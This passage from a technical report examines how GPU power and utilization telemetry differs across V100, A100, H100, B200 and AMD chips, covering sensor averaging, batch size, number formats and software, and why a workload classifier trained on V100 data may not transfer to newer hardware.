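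Dividing power by the chip's limit removed the conflict in the earlier 350-watt example, but it does not correct for differences in how sensors average power over time. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies workloads on AMD GPUs by how often their power reaches various multiples of the limit, from 0.5 to 2. Suppose a chip spends 20 milliseconds of each second at 1.5 times its limit and the rest at 0.6. A sensor with millisecond resolution shows the spike, but a one-second average shows a steady 0.62.

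Averaging every ten consecutive V100 readings would roughly imitate the H100's default field. Recovering the original swings from averaged H100 readings is much harder, because a swing reduced to 13 watts may be lost among other fluctuations, and one reduced to zero can't be recovered. Someone who wants one classifier for both chips would have to average the V100 data or collect the H100's instant field from the start.

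### Time the sensor never samples

The shorter windows have a drawback too, because they leave some of the chip's activity unmeasured. An A100 averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so its readings miss three-quarters of what the chip does. V100 readings miss half. When Yang and colleagues ran the same kernel four times in a 325-millisecond program on an A100, nvidia-smi could report anything from 80 to 200 watts.

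The effect is worst when the length of a job's power cycle nearly matches the sensor's sampling interval. Suppose each training step takes 100 milliseconds, with 60 at 400 watts and 40 at 100 watts. The true mean is 280 watts, but the A100 can report a constant 400 or a constant 100, depending on whether its 25-millisecond window always falls in the busy or the quiet part of the step. If each step takes 102 milliseconds instead, the window drifts slowly through the step, and the readings rise and fall every 5.1 seconds. A periodicity feature would then detect a strong 5.1-second cycle caused by the sampling.

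Yang and colleagues found that energy estimates for a 100-millisecond load on an A100 had errors with a standard deviation as high as 30%. It fell below 5% when they inserted a few 25-millisecond pauses between repetitions of the program, so that the sensor's sampling window covered different parts of the cycle. An outside monitor can't insert pauses into someone else's job, but real training steps vary in length, which should have a similar effect over a 30-second window. Mean power is therefore probably more reliable than fast rhythms in the readings.

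Yang and colleagues describe the H100's one-second average as a running average of the instant readings. If that is right, the average would not fill the gaps between those readings. For example, ten samples that all fall in the busy part of a 100-millisecond step still average to 400 watts.

One alternative is NVML's energy counter, which keeps a running total of the energy the GPU has used. Subtracting two readings and dividing by the time between them gives average power over any interval. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter as its main measure because one-second averages cannot resolve short periods of token generation. A new dataset could use the counter to average power over the same interval on several GPU models, but the MIT recordings contain only power draw.

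### H200 and Blackwell

No one appears to have published an equivalent test of the averaging window on an H200 or a B200. According to NVIDIA's 2025 guide, the default reading on both should be a one-second average, as on the H100.

The closest evidence comes from the GH200, which packages a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA CPU. Yang and colleagues ran separate loads on the two processors and found that the "instant" power field responded to both, even though it was listed among the GPU's readings. Using that field to recover rapid periodic changes in power would therefore have mixed CPU activity into the signal. The GPU's averaging window was also shorter, covering 20 of every 100 milliseconds. NVIDIA's current nvidia-smi manual lists GPU power and module power separately for Hopper and newer data-center products, with module power including the CPU and other components. A data collector has to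 record which of the two readings it used.

A flat power reading on the newest systems may also be accurate, because NVIDIA offers a feature on the GB300 that keeps the actual power draw up when a workload pauses.

Clock readings can also mislead a classifier. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that the processor clock is sampled at a single moment, while the counter for matrix-multiplication activity is averaged over the collection interval. During one sustained matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 megahertz, so a classifier that polls once a second gets a somewhat arbitrary value. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), the memory clock stayed at 1,593 megahertz on the H100 and 3,201 on the H200 at every power limit tested, so a decision tree that splits on it would distinguish chips rather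 than jobs.

### What the utilization readings count

As noted earlier, NVML's "GPU utilization" measures how much of the time the GPU is busy, not how hard it is working. NVIDIA says the sample period is between one-sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. By the same formula as for power, if activity swings smoothly between 0% and 100% at 2.5 hertz, the reading swings by 74 percentage points with the shortest period and by 13 with the longest. NVIDIA's definition does not list the period for each product.

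Since the Hopper generation, NVML has offered finer measures through a set of hardware counters called GPM. Among other things, they measure how many of the chip's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), are active and what mix of arithmetic they perform. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) collected these counters for four weeks on 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The ordinary utilization reading had a correlation of 0.79 with power. The correlation was 0.86 for the GPM version, which counts continuously instead of sampling, and 0.95 for SM utilization.

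SM utilization is a better guide than ordinary utilization to how hard the chip is working, but GPM doesn't provide it on a V100 or A100. It also depends on clock speed, because it is measured in clock cycles rather than time. In Wassermann and colleagues' tests on three applications, the raw value differed from the NVIDIA detailed profiler's value by 28 percentage points on average. Correcting for clock speed reduced the difference to about 2 points.

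"Memory utilization" also measures the share of time the chip spends moving data to or from memory, however little it moves. NVIDIA's data-center monitoring software, DCGM, has a similar-sounding counter called DRAM Active, which measures the fraction of clock cycles in which memory is moving data. In practice it peaks at about 80%, according to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*. A classifier trained on memory utilization and given DRAM Active would underestimate how heavily a job uses memory.

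### Readings that go missing

Some readings are unavailable on certain GPUs or in certain configurations. From the Ampere generation onward, a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets operators divide one data-center GPU into several smaller ones. According to NVIDIA's manual, GPU and memory utilization are unavailable when MIG is on. A classifier trained on the seven MIT sensors would then have at most five of them. Memory temperature, another of the seven, is available only on some products.

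Other readings remain available but change meaning. Some products also report temperature as a margin below the maximum, which shrinks as the chip heats up. A collector that used this margin in place of ordinary temperature would reverse the relationship between temperature and load. On systems where the operating system manages the GPU's memory, "memory used" can stay high after a job ends because the memory isn't released immediately. The PCIe traffic reading, which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, covers only the last 20 milliseconds, so polling once a second misses 98% of each second. Some newer systems also connect the CPU and GPU mainly by a different link, so PCIe traffic captures little of the data moving between them.

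DCGM can supply detailed activity counters on GPUs older than Hopper, but on Ampere and earlier chips some groups of counters share hardware and cannot run at the same time, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*. NVIDIA lists the default rate as one reading a second and the maximum as ten.

Gaps like these can change the labels as well as the features. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded 756 GPUs of six types, including the A100, H100 and B200. Some types lacked certain activity counters, and some lacked counters for NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Lei and colleagues marked a running job as inactive when all its signals were low, ignoring any that were missing. That is sensible for measuring energy, but a GPU with fewer counters can meet the rule more easily, so "inactive" does not mean quite the same thing on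 all six types.

### AMD GPUs and other accelerators

AMD's chips also report power and utilization, but through different software and with different averaging. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar square-wave test on two AMD models in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, alternating one second of activity with one second of rest. On the MI250X, the reported average power took a few seconds to rise from idle to full load, so it never reached the idle or full-load level during the test. On the MI300A, the newer "current power" reading took about half a second to make the same rise. AMD does not document how either reading is averaged.

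McDaniel and colleagues avoided the averaging by using AMD's energy counter, which updates every millisecond. Power calculated from this counter followed the square wave closely. Across 512 MI250Xs, it began to miss changes only when a full cycle took less than about 4 milliseconds. The counter can therefore capture much faster rhythms than NVIDIA's standard power field, while AMD's average power on the MI250X captures only slower ones. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that only a few studies have examined the accuracy of AMD's sensors.

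The same function can also return different quantities on different AMD generations. AMD's *Power Queries* describes a general-purpose function that returns current power if the device supports it and average power if not. The function also indicates which type it returned, but a collector that saves only the number loses that information.

Power readings can also cover different hardware. Each MI250X contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs, but its power sensor reports one total for both. If one processor trains a model while the other serves a chatbot, the two jobs share a power reading. The MI300A reports one power figure for its CPU, GPU and memory combined. When operators partition a newer AMD chip, the power reading applies only to the first partition, and the others report zero, according to AMD's *List of Available Metrics*. A classifier that treats those zeros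 as real measurements would label busy partitions as idle.

Some fields have no close equivalent across vendors. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* separates memory power from total power on the H100 and H200. *CompPow* (2026) uses a specialized measurement method to divide the power of AMD's MI300X among its compute chips, input-output chips and memory. Lei and colleagues found no breakdown by component that was available on all the NVIDIA GPUs in their cluster. Google's TPUs do not use NVML, so someone would have to match each field to one in Google's monitoring software, and check what each one averages, before a classifier trained on NVIDIA telemetry could accept their data.

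## How does a faster GPU change the telemetry of the same job?

Even with identical sensors, the same job would produce different telemetry on a newer GPU. Newer chips draw more power, hold more data and finish each step sooner, but power, memory and speed have grown at different rates. From the V100 to the B200, the power limit grew by a factor of 3.3, memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads and writes its memory) by 8.6, and peak 16-bit arithmetic speed by 18.

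The figures below come from NVIDIA's datasheets for the V100 (2019), A100 and Blackwell, and from its H100 product page. One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. The headline speeds for the H100 and B200 assume sparsity, a technique that doubles the peak (NVIDIA, 2022). The table gives the speeds without sparsity, which are half the headline figures.

| GPU | Power limit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak 16-bit speed | Ridge point |
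|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (SXM2) | 300 W | 16 or 32 GB | 0.90 TB/s | 125 TFLOPS | 139 FLOP per byte |
| A100 (SXM, 80 GB) | 400 W | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | 153 FLOP per byte |
| H100 (SXM) | 700 W | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOPS | 295 FLOP per byte |
| B200 (HGX) | 1,000 W | 180 GB | 7.7 TB/s | 2,250 TFLOPS | 292 FLOP per byte |

A chip's ridge point is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. It is the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

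These numbers can vary between versions of the same GPU model. The 40-gigabyte A100 has slower memory, which puts its ridge point at 201. The H100 NVL, a version that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, has a power limit of 350 to 400 watts, about half that of the SXM version.

### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

An operation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved to or from memory. The operation's maximum speed is the smaller of the chip's peak speed and the arithmetic intensity multiplied by the memory bandwidth. These two limits are equal at an intensity called the ridge point. An operation is memory-bound below the ridge point, where the arithmetic units wait for data, and compute-bound above it, where data arrive faster than the chip can process them.

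Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers moves six bytes per addition, so it is memory-bound on all four GPUs. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations and moves at least 6*n*² bytes, so its intensity is up to *n*/3. When *n* is 6,000, the intensity is up to 2,000 FLOP per byte, and the multiplication is compute-bound on all four.

Between these extremes, the chip determines whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits the operation. At 200 FLOP per byte, an operation is compute-bound on the V100 and memory-bound on the H100. The V100 could run its arithmetic units at full speed while using 69% of its memory bandwidth, whereas the H100 could use all its memory bandwidth but only 68% of its arithmetic speed. A classifier that had learned to recognize this job on the V100 by its busy arithmetic units and partly idle memory would receive the opposite pattern from the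 H100.

A classifier could not identify training just from which side of the ridge a job falls on. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 NVL, mostly image-network inference and language-model prefill. In 101 of them (35%), the arithmetic intensity fell within the range they had measured for training. They concluded that a classifier must use how telemetry changes over time.

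Uneven speed-ups also change the proportions of a training step. From the V100 to the H100, peak arithmetic became 7.9 times faster, memory 3.7 times faster, and NVLink connections between GPUs 3 times faster. Suppose a step on the V100 takes 1,000 milliseconds, with 700 spent on compute-bound work, 200 on memory-bound work and 100 on communication. If each part sped up by its full ratio, the step would take about 176 milliseconds on the H100. The compute-bound share would fall from 70% to 50%, so each cycle in the telemetry would change shape as well as become shorter.

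### When the rest of the computer does not speed up

A job spends some of its time on work outside the GPU, such as reading files and decoding images on the CPU. A faster GPU doesn't shorten this work. Suppose each step has 200 milliseconds of data loading followed by 800 milliseconds of GPU work. The GPU is busy 80% of the time, and the utilization pattern repeats every second. If a new GPU is four times faster, the GPU work takes 200 milliseconds, utilization falls to 50%, and the pattern repeats every 0.4 seconds.

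Many training programs load the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. This hides the loading time until the GPU becomes faster than the loader:

| GPU speed-up | Loading first: step time | Loading first: utilization | Loading in parallel: step time | Loading in parallel: utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1,000 ms | 80% | 800 ms | 100% |
| 2× | 600 ms | 67% | 400 ms | 100% |
| 4× | 400 ms | 50% | 200 ms | 100% |
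| 8× | 300 ms | 33% | 200 ms | 50% |

With parallel loading, a classifier might therefore still work well after one hardware upgrade and fail after the next, even though the job and the loader are the same.

Real jobs can put heavy demands on the host. In NVIDIA's V100 datasheet, one GPU trains ResNet-50 on 1,525 images a second in batches of 256, or about 0.17 seconds per step. A GPU four times as fast would need 6,100 images a second from the host.

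The PCIe link to the host has also sped up less than the chip's arithmetic. Ibrahim, Nguyen and colleagues calculated in *Architectural Requirements for Deep Learning Workloads in HPC Environments* that a V100 must perform over 7,812 operations on each byte that arrives over PCIe to stay compute-bound. By the same calculation, the figure is about 15,500 for an H100 and 35,000 for a B200. Ibrahim and colleagues studied one image network and two scientific ones on V100s, and found that the scientific jobs already needed more PCIe and storage bandwidth than their systems provided. This problem affects language models less because text takes up far less space than images or climate data.

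### A cutoff in watts

As with clusters A and B earlier, a cutoff in watts can fail on newer chips. In another invented example, V100 training jobs draw 210 to 285 watts and inference jobs draw 90 to 165, so a decision tree puts its first cutoff halfway between the two ranges, at about 188 watts. On the H100, training jobs draw 455 to 665 watts and inference jobs draw 210 to 420, so both kinds go down the "training" branch. Only a job that left the H100 nearly idle would fall below the cutoff.

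The error also makes part of the tree useless. For example, the low-power branch could then split on memory use to separate inference from video rendering. Those splits might work well on an H100, but almost no H100 job would reach them.

### Dividing by the power limit

The simplest fix is to express power as a fraction of the chip's limit. In the invented example, the cutoff becomes 0.625. H100 training jobs draw 0.65 to 0.95 of the limit and inference jobs draw 0.30 to 0.60, so the tree labels all of them correctly.

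This works only if a job uses about the same fraction of the limit on both chips. *EnergAIzer*, a method for predicting GPU power by Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), helps explain why it might not. It treats power as the sum of an idle part, which hardly depends on the job, and a dynamic part:

dynamic power = *αCV*²*f*

Here *α* is how active the circuits are, *C* is a constant for the hardware, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. The chip stays within its power limit by lowering its voltage and frequency, so the formula has no separate term for the limit.

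The activity *α* can change when the same job moves to a larger chip. A kernel divides its work into blocks, and each block runs on one of the chip's SMs (processing units). An A100 has 108 SMs and an H100 has 132. If a kernel has 108 equal blocks and each SM runs at most one, every SM on the A100 is busy, but 24 on the H100 (18%) are idle. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of idle SMs by comparing matrix multiplications that took about the same time but spread their blocks differently across the SMs, and found that one drew 54 watts and another drew 150.

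Idle power as a fraction of the power limit also varies between GPUs. Jain and colleagues, whose Minos system divides power by the limit, report that a nearly idle AMD MI300X draws about 170 watts, which is 23% of its 750-watt limit. An H100 drawing about 100 watts is at 14% of its limit.

Operators can also lower the power limit on the H100 and B200. The V100 has an efficiency mode that, according to NVIDIA, delivers up to 80% of the performance at half the power. A V100 running steadily at 150 watts in this mode is at 0.5 of its rated limit, but could be at 1.0 of the limit in force. Telemetry should therefore include the limit in force along with the readings.

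Dividing memory use by the GPU's capacity may make transfer worse. A job that needs 20 gigabytes fills 63% of a 32-gigabyte V100, 25% of an H100 and 11% of a B200, but its raw memory use is 20 gigabytes on all three. Division helps only if users enlarge their jobs to fill the new card.

### What Minos keeps and discards

Minos divides the readings by the limit, discards those below half the limit, and sorts the rest into bins, each a tenth of the limit wide by default. It records the fraction in each bin, then finds the known workload with the most similar fractions. Jain and colleagues use the match to predict how a new job will respond to a lower clock speed. In a test that left out one of 11 workloads at a time, the average error in predicted peak power was 4%.

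That test ran entirely on the MI300X, so it shows transfer to new workloads but not to new chips. Minos's groups also don't match the labels a training detector needs. For example, its "high-spike" group contains image generation and language-model inference alongside simulations of materials and fluids.

The bins ignore the order of the readings, so they don't capture rhythm. In the data-loading example, suppose the V100 draws 280 watts when busy and 60 when waiting, and the H100 draws 650 and 100. Both draw 0.93 of their power limit when busy and less than half of it when waiting. Minos would discard the waiting time and give both runs the same description. This makes it robust to the slow loader, but the description also wouldn't distinguish a job that pauses every second from one that never pauses.

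Ordinary averages of normalized power include the pauses. The job averages 236 watts on the V100, or 0.79 of the power limit, and 375 watts on the H100, or 0.54. With its cutoff at 0.625, the tree would classify this training job as "training" on the V100 and "inference" on the H100. Dividing by the limit corrects for the difference in power during busy periods, but not for the smaller share of time those periods occupy on the H100.

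### Scaling each GPU by its own readings

Another remedy is to standardize power readings separately for each GPU model, which requires no specifications. A reading of +1 then means one standard deviation above the average for that GPU model, whichever chip it comes from. This method requires telemetry from the target system but no labels.

A cutoff set relative to each cluster's average is vulnerable to label shift, a difference in the mix of jobs between clusters. Suppose half the jobs on the V100 cluster are training, so the cutoff lies near the average. If the H100 cluster runs only inference, the classifier would still label about half its jobs as training, because roughly half lie above that cluster's average.

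Scaling between two known loads avoids this. An operator can record each GPU model at idle and during a standard heavy calculation, then rescale every reading so that idle is 0 and the heavy calculation is 1. This corrects for differences in idle power and doesn't depend on what else the cluster runs, but the operator must be able to run the heavy calculation on the target GPU. It also doesn't undo changes in the job's rhythm.

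### Dropping level features

Rahman and Tajdari's second stage, which separates training from inference, drops many level features instead of rescaling them. The first stage keeps them because distinguishing AI from other work relies heavily on power draw and peak memory. A hardware change can therefore still cause errors in the first stage, and a training job labeled "other" there never reaches the second.

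The second stage leaves out the averages, percentiles, minimums, maximums and ranges of memory use, power and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari don't list standard deviations or the slope of memory use among the dropped features, though these also depend on size. A swing equal to a third of the power limit is 100 watts on a V100 and 233 watts on an H100, so the standard deviation more than doubles. They don't list average utilization either, though it can also change with the chip despite being a percentage. In the data-loading example, it fell from 80% to 50%.

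A stricter approach standardizes each window using its own average and standard deviation. The result is amplitude-free, meaning that multiplying every reading by a constant, or adding a constant to every reading, does not change it.

Amplitude-free features are especially useful for measurements taken outside the GPU, for example with a current probe on a power cable. Such a reading depends on the probe's calibration and on everything else the cable supplies. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug that measured a whole desktop computer. Across 13 ordinary workloads, the best-fitting line was:

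wall power = 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts

Standardizing each window would remove the slope of 0.97 and the offset of 76 watts, but not the remaining scatter around the line, typically 38 watts, because that scatter varies from moment to moment.

But standardization also removes information about the size of the power swings. A steady job whose power varies by 2 watts and a training job whose power swings by 200 watts have the same standard deviation after standardization. Random noise in the steady job then looks as large as the training rhythm, and the classifier can tell them apart only because the noise is irregular.

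### Shape features depend on speed

Many shape features depend on how fast the job runs. Rahman and Tajdari compute autocorrelations at fixed lags of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 readings, which at one reading a second means the same number of seconds. Suppose a job's power rises and falls smoothly every 10 seconds, and a new GPU shortens the cycle to 2.5 seconds:

| Lag | Autocorrelation, 10 s cycle | Autocorrelation, 2.5 s cycle |
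|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 2 s | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 s | −1 | 1 |
| 10 s | 1 | 1 |
| 20 s | 1 | 1 |

Two of the five features change sign. Dividing power by the power limit doesn't change any number in the table, because a constant multiplier cancels out of an autocorrelation. Amplitude-free features have the same weakness.

A designer could use the height of the strongest autocorrelation peak at any lag, or measure time in cycles instead of seconds. Either would make the two versions of this job look alike. But neither would fully correct for the change in the data-loading example, where the busy part of each cycle shrank from 80% to 50%.

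Both also require readings frequent enough to capture the cycle. With one instantaneous reading a second, the data-loading job would look constant on the older GPU, where its cycle lasts exactly one second. On the newer GPU, where the cycle lasts 0.4 seconds, the readings would alternate between busy and waiting, so the job would look more periodic than on the older GPU, with a false two-second cycle.

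### Measurements of the same job on different GPUs

No one appears to have published power recordings of the same training job, with the same software and batch size, on all four of these GPUs. The closest evidence on training comes from Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, who found that fine-tuning has shorter steps and higher power on H100s and H200s. This matches the direction of the changes worked out above, but not necessarily their size.

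Jain and colleagues compared one inference job, using a Llama 3 language model, on two generations of AMD GPU. Its power spikes reached 450 watts on an MI210, or 1.5 times the GPU's 300-watt limit (the paper rounds this down to 1.4), and 1,290 watts on an MI300X, or 1.7 times its 750-watt limit. Dividing by the limit therefore removed most of the difference between the GPUs, but not all of it. Minos also puts spikes at 1.5 and 1.7 times the limit in different bins, and its similarity measure does not count nearby bins as more alike than distant ones.

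NVIDIA projects that a system with four Blackwell GPUs will train GraphCast, a weather model, 1.8 times as fast as one with four Hopper GPUs, and a language model with 25 billion parameters 2.3 times as fast. If both jobs took 10 seconds per step on the older system, they would take 5.6 and 4.3 seconds per step on the newer one, so no single correction to the time axis would work for both.

Some of the change in power is predictable when the job is known. Lee and colleagues developed *EnergAIzer* on Ampere GPUs and used it to forecast power on newer chips, with an average error of 7% on an H100 and 13% on Ada Lovelace GPUs. The forecast starts from the sizes of the job's matrices and the way its kernels divide the work. A cluster operator with the code for a set of jobs could use such forecasts to estimate how much their power draw will change on a new chip. An outside monitor with only telemetry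 could not make these forecasts, because they require knowing what the job is.

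## How do batch size, precision and software change the telemetry?

When users move to a new GPU, they often also raise the batch size (the number of examples per step) to fill the larger memory, switch to a number format that the new chip supports, and install newer software. Each of these changes can affect power, memory use and step time, even on the old chip.

### Batch size and arithmetic intensity

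Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Suppose the inputs have *B* rows and *d* columns, and the weights form a *d* × *d* matrix. Each of the *Bd* outputs takes *d* multiplications and *d* additions, so the total is 2*Bd*² operations. The chip reads *Bd* inputs and *d*² weights, and writes *Bd* outputs. If each number takes *b* bytes, the arithmetic intensity is:

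2*Bd*² / *b*(*d*² + 2*Bd*) = 2*Bd* / *b*(*d* + 2*B*)

With a width of 4,096, a batch of 256 and 16-bit numbers (two bytes each), the multiplication performs 228 FLOP per byte. This is above the V100's ridge point of 139, so arithmetic speed limits the multiplication on that chip, and it needs only 61% of the memory bandwidth. The H100's ridge point is higher, at 295, so memory bandwidth is the limit there, and the arithmetic units reach at most 77% of their peak speed.

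Batch size matters because the chip has to read the weights whether it applies them to one row or a thousand:

| Rows | FLOP per byte | V100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Memory-bound | Memory-bound |
| 32 | 32 | Memory-bound | Memory-bound |
| 256 | 228 | Compute-bound | Memory-bound |
| 1,024 | 683 | Compute-bound | Compute-bound |
| 8,192 | 1,638 | Compute-bound | Compute-bound |

In a language model, each token is a row. During training and prefill, a single sequence of 1,024 tokens makes the multiplication compute-bound on both chips. During decode, each request adds only one row per step, so 256 rows require 256 simultaneous requests. The two chips therefore differ most on busy inference servers. A whole decode step has a lower intensity than the multiplication in the table, because the chip also reads a separate cache of earlier tokens for each request.

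### What batch size does to the readings

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured these effects in almost 3,000 training runs of language models on six GPUs. When the batch grew from 1 to 128 on an A100, average power rose from 189 to 307 watts, while the share of peak arithmetic speed in use rose from 0.4% to 28.1%. Utilization on the NVIDIA GPUs was 40% to 55% at batch 1 and leveled off near 90%.

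If that A100 was the 400-watt version, its power draw rose from 0.47 to 0.77 of the limit. A classifier using the 0.625 cutoff from the earlier invented example would label the same training job "inference" at batch 1 and "training" at batch 128. The L4, which has a 72-watt limit, went only from 63 to 70 watts, and an AMD MI210 reported 100% utilization at every batch size.

Low utilization at small batches comes partly from gaps between kernels. *Chopper* (2025), a study of language-model training, reports that these gaps take up a smaller share of time as the batch grows, and that throughput is about 30% lower at batch 1.

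Batch size also changes how power varies over time. In the fine-tuning runs of Wang and colleagues, larger batches lengthened each iteration and made power ramps steeper. Average power rose only moderately, but the lowest readings rose sharply at first and then leveled off. The power trace was least regular at intermediate batch sizes.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the memory for inputs and intermediate results also grows in proportion to batch size, while the memory for the model stays fixed. The two scientific networks they studied needed one to three gigabytes per example for intermediate results alone, so memory capacity limited the batch size.

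This links batch size to hardware. Suppose a job needs 1 gigabyte for the model and 2 gigabytes per example, and takes one second per step on a 16-gigabyte V100, where seven examples fit. The user moves it to an 80-gigabyte H100 that processes each example five times as fast:

| | V100, batch 7 | H100, batch still 7 | H100, batch raised to 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step time | 1.0 s | 0.2 s | 1.1 s |
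| Memory needed | 15 GB | 15 GB | 79 GB |
| Share of capacity | 94% | 19% | 99% |

When a job moves to a GPU with more memory and the batch size stays the same, memory use in gigabytes transfers but the telemetry's timing patterns do not. If the user instead increases the batch size to fill the GPU's memory, the timing patterns and the percentage of memory used transfer, but the number of gigabytes does not. The right correction therefore depends on what users do with the extra memory, which can't be determined from the chip's specifications. An experiment that runs identical scripts on every GPU tests only the case where the batch size stays the same.

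### Number formats

Precision is the number of bits a program uses for each number. FP32 is the standard 32-bit format. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, and BF16 covers the same range as FP32 with fewer significant digits. TF32 rounds numbers to 19 bits for multiplication but stores them in 32 bits. FP8 and FP4 use 8 and 4 bits. According to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), NVIDIA introduced TF32 with the A100, FP8 with the H100 and FP4 with the B200.

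| Format | Bytes per number | First data-center GPU with matrix hardware for it | Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | Intensity of the example above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | None (ordinary units) | 32 GB | 114 |
| TF32 | 4 | A100 | 32 GB | 114 |
| FP16 | 2 | V100 | 16 GB | 228 |
| BF16 | 2 | A100 | 16 GB | 228 |
| FP8 | 1 | H100 | 8 GB | 455 |
| FP4 | 0.5 | B200 | 4 GB | 910 |

The MIT recordings come from V100s, so they contain no examples of training that uses matrix hardware for TF32, BF16, FP8 or FP4.

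Switching the example from 16-bit to 8-bit precision doubles its intensity to 455 FLOP per byte. But the H100's peak arithmetic speed also doubles in FP8, which raises its ridge point to about 591. The multiplication is still memory-bound, and the arithmetic units still reach 77% of their peak. Ideally, the only change is that each step takes half as long.

Some inference software stores only the weights in 8 bits and converts them to 16 bits before multiplying. The chip then reads half as many bytes for the weights but still computes at 16-bit speed. In the example, the intensity is 410, above the H100's ridge point of 295, so the multiplication is compute-bound, unlike in the pure 16-bit and pure 8-bit versions.

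### How precision affects power, speed and memory

Compressing a model's weights can lower power on one chip and raise it on another. Wang and colleagues served the same models with weights in BF16, FP8 and INT4, a 4-bit integer format. On the H200, both compressed formats lowered power. For an 8-billion-parameter model serving 32 requests with an average context of 512 tokens, their fitted formula gives 612 watts in BF16 and 519 in FP8. The A100 drew up to 15% more power with compressed weights than with BF16. It has no FP8 hardware, so the inference server, vLLM, converts FP8 weights to 16 bits inside every multiplication. For INT4, vLLM uses a different kernel on each chip. A classifier that had learned on H200s to associate lower power with compressed weights would be wrong on the A100.

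The number format also doesn't reliably predict speed. On a GB200, FP8 should be four times as fast as TF32, and NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, should be eight times as fast. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* reports measured ratios of 3.27 and 6.10 for large matrices, and NVFP4's advantage is even smaller for small matrices. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), 8-bit weights cut memory use on an H100 by nearly 40%, but FP16 still generated tokens fastest, possibly because converting the 8-bit weights back takes time.

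A GPU drawing half its maximum power may be doing very little arithmetic. In *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), an H100 drew 350 watts, half its limit, while multiplying small FP8 matrices at 11% of its peak speed. Power draw also depends on number format. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured about 46 watts for FP8 and 17 watts for FP4 in small test programs on one Blackwell chip.

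The number format can change without any edit to the job's code. Enskat and Wiesner report that, with a PyTorch setting that lets FP32 programs use faster hardware, the same nominal FP32 job ran on TF32 hardware on the A100, FP16 hardware on a Turing card and BF16 hardware on the AMD chip. On a GB200, an environment variable can make the software build FP32 results out of BF16 multiplications. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that ordinary FP32 draws less power than this method but takes more than twice as long.

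How much peak speed a job gains from newer hardware depends on its precision. From the V100 to the A100, peak FP16 speed rises by a factor of 2.5, but the peak for an FP32 job that switches to TF32 rises from 15.7 to 156 TFLOPS, a factor of almost ten.

Enskat and Wiesner also tried to predict power from the share of peak speed a job achieved. The average error fell from around 10% with one formula per GPU to about 1% with a separate formula for each combination of precision and batch size, though the 1% was measured on the same data they used to fit the formulas. Almost all of the remaining error was measurement noise. A classifier that uses only telemetry isn't given the precision or batch size.

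### When "memory used" stops measuring the job

NVML's memory reading counts all the memory a program has reserved, whether or not that memory holds data. By default, TensorFlow reserves nearly all of a GPU's memory when it starts. Inference servers such as vLLM also reserve most of the GPU's memory, to hold the model's weights and the cache for future requests. PyTorch reserves memory as it needs it but keeps freed memory for reuse, so the reading tends to climb to a peak and stay there.

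If an inference server reserves 90% of GPU memory, the memory reading is 72 GB on an 80 GB H100 and 162 GB on a 180 GB B200. On either card, the reading is the same whether the model has 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, runs in BF16 or FP8, or serves one request or a hundred. Because the reading depends on the card and a software setting, a decision tree that splits on it learns about those instead of the workload.

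Features based on changes in memory use also become less useful. Rahman and Tajdari include the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time until it levels off. When a program allocates all its memory at once, both features describe how the software starts. In the MIT challenge, 13 of the best method's 28 features involve used or free memory, and a constant reading doesn't show how the job varies during the window.

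The framework can track how much of its claimed memory is in use, but an outside monitor with only NVML readings can't. Ibrahim and colleagues could check how memory use grew with batch size because they used TensorBoard, TensorFlow's monitoring tool, which tracks it inside the program.

### Fused kernels, compilation and data loading

A fused kernel combines several operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip. The best-known example, FlashAttention, performs the two matrix multiplications of attention and the step between them in one pass, as Lee and colleagues describe. Attention compares every token in a sequence with every other, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens produces a table of about 4.2 million scores for each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the operation).

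With 16-bit numbers and a head 128 numbers wide, the two multiplications take 2.1 billion operations. Without fusion, the chip twice writes the table to memory and reads it back, for a total of about 36 megabytes of traffic and an intensity of 60 FLOP per byte. With fusion, it moves only the inputs and outputs, about 2 megabytes, and the intensity rises to about 1,000. A software update that adds fusion can therefore change attention from memory-bound to compute-bound on every GPU from the V100 to the B200.

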